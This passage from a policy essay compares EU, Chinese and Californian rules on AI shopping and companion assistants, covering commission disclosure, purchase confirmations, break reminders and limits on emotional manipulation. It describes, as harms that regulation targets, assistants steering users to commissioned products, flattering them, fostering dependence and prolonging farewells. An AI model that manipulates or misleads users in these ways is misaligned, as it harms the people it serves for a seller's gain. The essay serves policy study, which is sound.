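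One article would stop traders from targeting advertisements with profiles built on sensitive data, which under EU law includes data about health. A company could not use a record of the woman's hay fever to aim antihistamine advertisements at her, though the fact that she drives does not count as sensitive data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the blog points out that the article does not include this ban.

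Article 26 would cover software that can make contracts for consumers, such as a speaker that orders medicine, even if the speaker belongs to the shop that sells it. A chatbot that only gives advice would be covered only by the general rules. On first use, customers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some or none. Whatever they chose, a provider that takes payment for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation each time.

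*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by two lawyers at William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". That description is generous, because a loyal adviser wouldn't recommend the more expensive of two equally good medicines to earn a commission, whereas this assistant could if it disclosed the commission and the customer agreed. Still, a question that customers have to answer is harder to overlook than a label. The rule would also give companies a reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because an assistant funded by commissions would have to interrupt its user while shopping, unlike one funded by subscriptions.

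Both digital rights campaigners and industry have criticised the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Labels had only a weak effect in the book experiment, which supports her criticism where Article 26 relies on disclosure. She also reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Peters (2026), writing for a technology industry association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, objects that the proposal duplicates existing law. That is partly true of hidden commissions, but the old directive doesn't require an assistant to stop and ask. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act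 and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices.

### China and California

China has gone furthest in regulating how an assistant behaves towards its user. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued final rules on 10 April 2026, following a draft in December 2025 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to public services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They expressly exclude customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The rules therefore don't cover an ordinary shopping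 or advice assistant unless it also offers lasting companionship.

Companies covered by the rules must tell people that they are talking to AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must also remind that user that the content comes from AI, and show how long the user has been talking after every two hours of continuous use. Companies may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate their emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly without prolonging the conversation, which would rule out messages like "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Users can copy and delete their chat histories, and companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats.

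These rules match the evidence on flattery and farewells better than any European or American law described here. But officials have wide discretion over what counts as "excessively", and the same article forbids content that violates "socialist core values", so it imposes political censorship as well as protecting users from manipulation. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can order a company to stop providing the service.

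The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would take such a chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company must always tell users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

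The law excludes bots used only for customer service. It also excludes stand-alone speakers that work as voice assistants, if they don't sustain a relationship or give answers likely to stir the user's emotions. The speaker that recommended an antihistamine is probably exempt today, but it might lose that exemption if its maker gave it a long memory and an affectionate manner. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects the uncertainty to continue. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens* warned that it might cover assistants that do more than customer service. SB 243 doesn't require even a covered assistant to mention a commission, so a Californian customer would have to rely on general law against deceptive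 advertising.

### One set of limits or several

One argument for uniform limits is that the same assistant may now do many jobs, such as comparing medicines and comforting people. California and China both regulate services by purpose, which invites disputes about how to classify a product and can leave an assistant's sales talk unregulated even when its companionship is regulated. Uniform rules are also easier to enforce. The European Commission blames some of the legal uncertainty in Europe on differing national interpretations of the current directive, and wants to replace 27 national versions with one text.

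The harms depend on what an assistant is used for and who uses it. A reminder to take a break makes sense in a companion app but not in a satnav on a long drive. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on "precise regulation" of humanlike AI in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that China's rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should also consider their mental state. They propose assessing risks in advance and giving companies different duties depending on whether they provide a service directly or indirectly. But to take users' mental state into account, a company would have to learn more about their mental health, and it could use the same knowledge to sell to them.

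Culture is a weaker reason for different rules. Humanlike design had opposite effects in Brazil and Japan, but this finding came from exploratory comparisons. It is too weak to justify a separate law for each country, though it is a good reason to test designs locally. Hidden commissions, by contrast, deceive customers equally in both countries.

Regulators could combine the two approaches by setting the required result and letting companies choose the design. They might require that most customers in each market can identify, before they buy, which recommendations were paid for. A chime might achieve this in one country and a spoken sentence in another. The labels in the book experiment would probably fail such a test, since the average detection score was only 35 per cent. Companies would have to pay for regular testing, which is a bigger burden for a small firm than for Amazon, and regulators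 would need access to the results.
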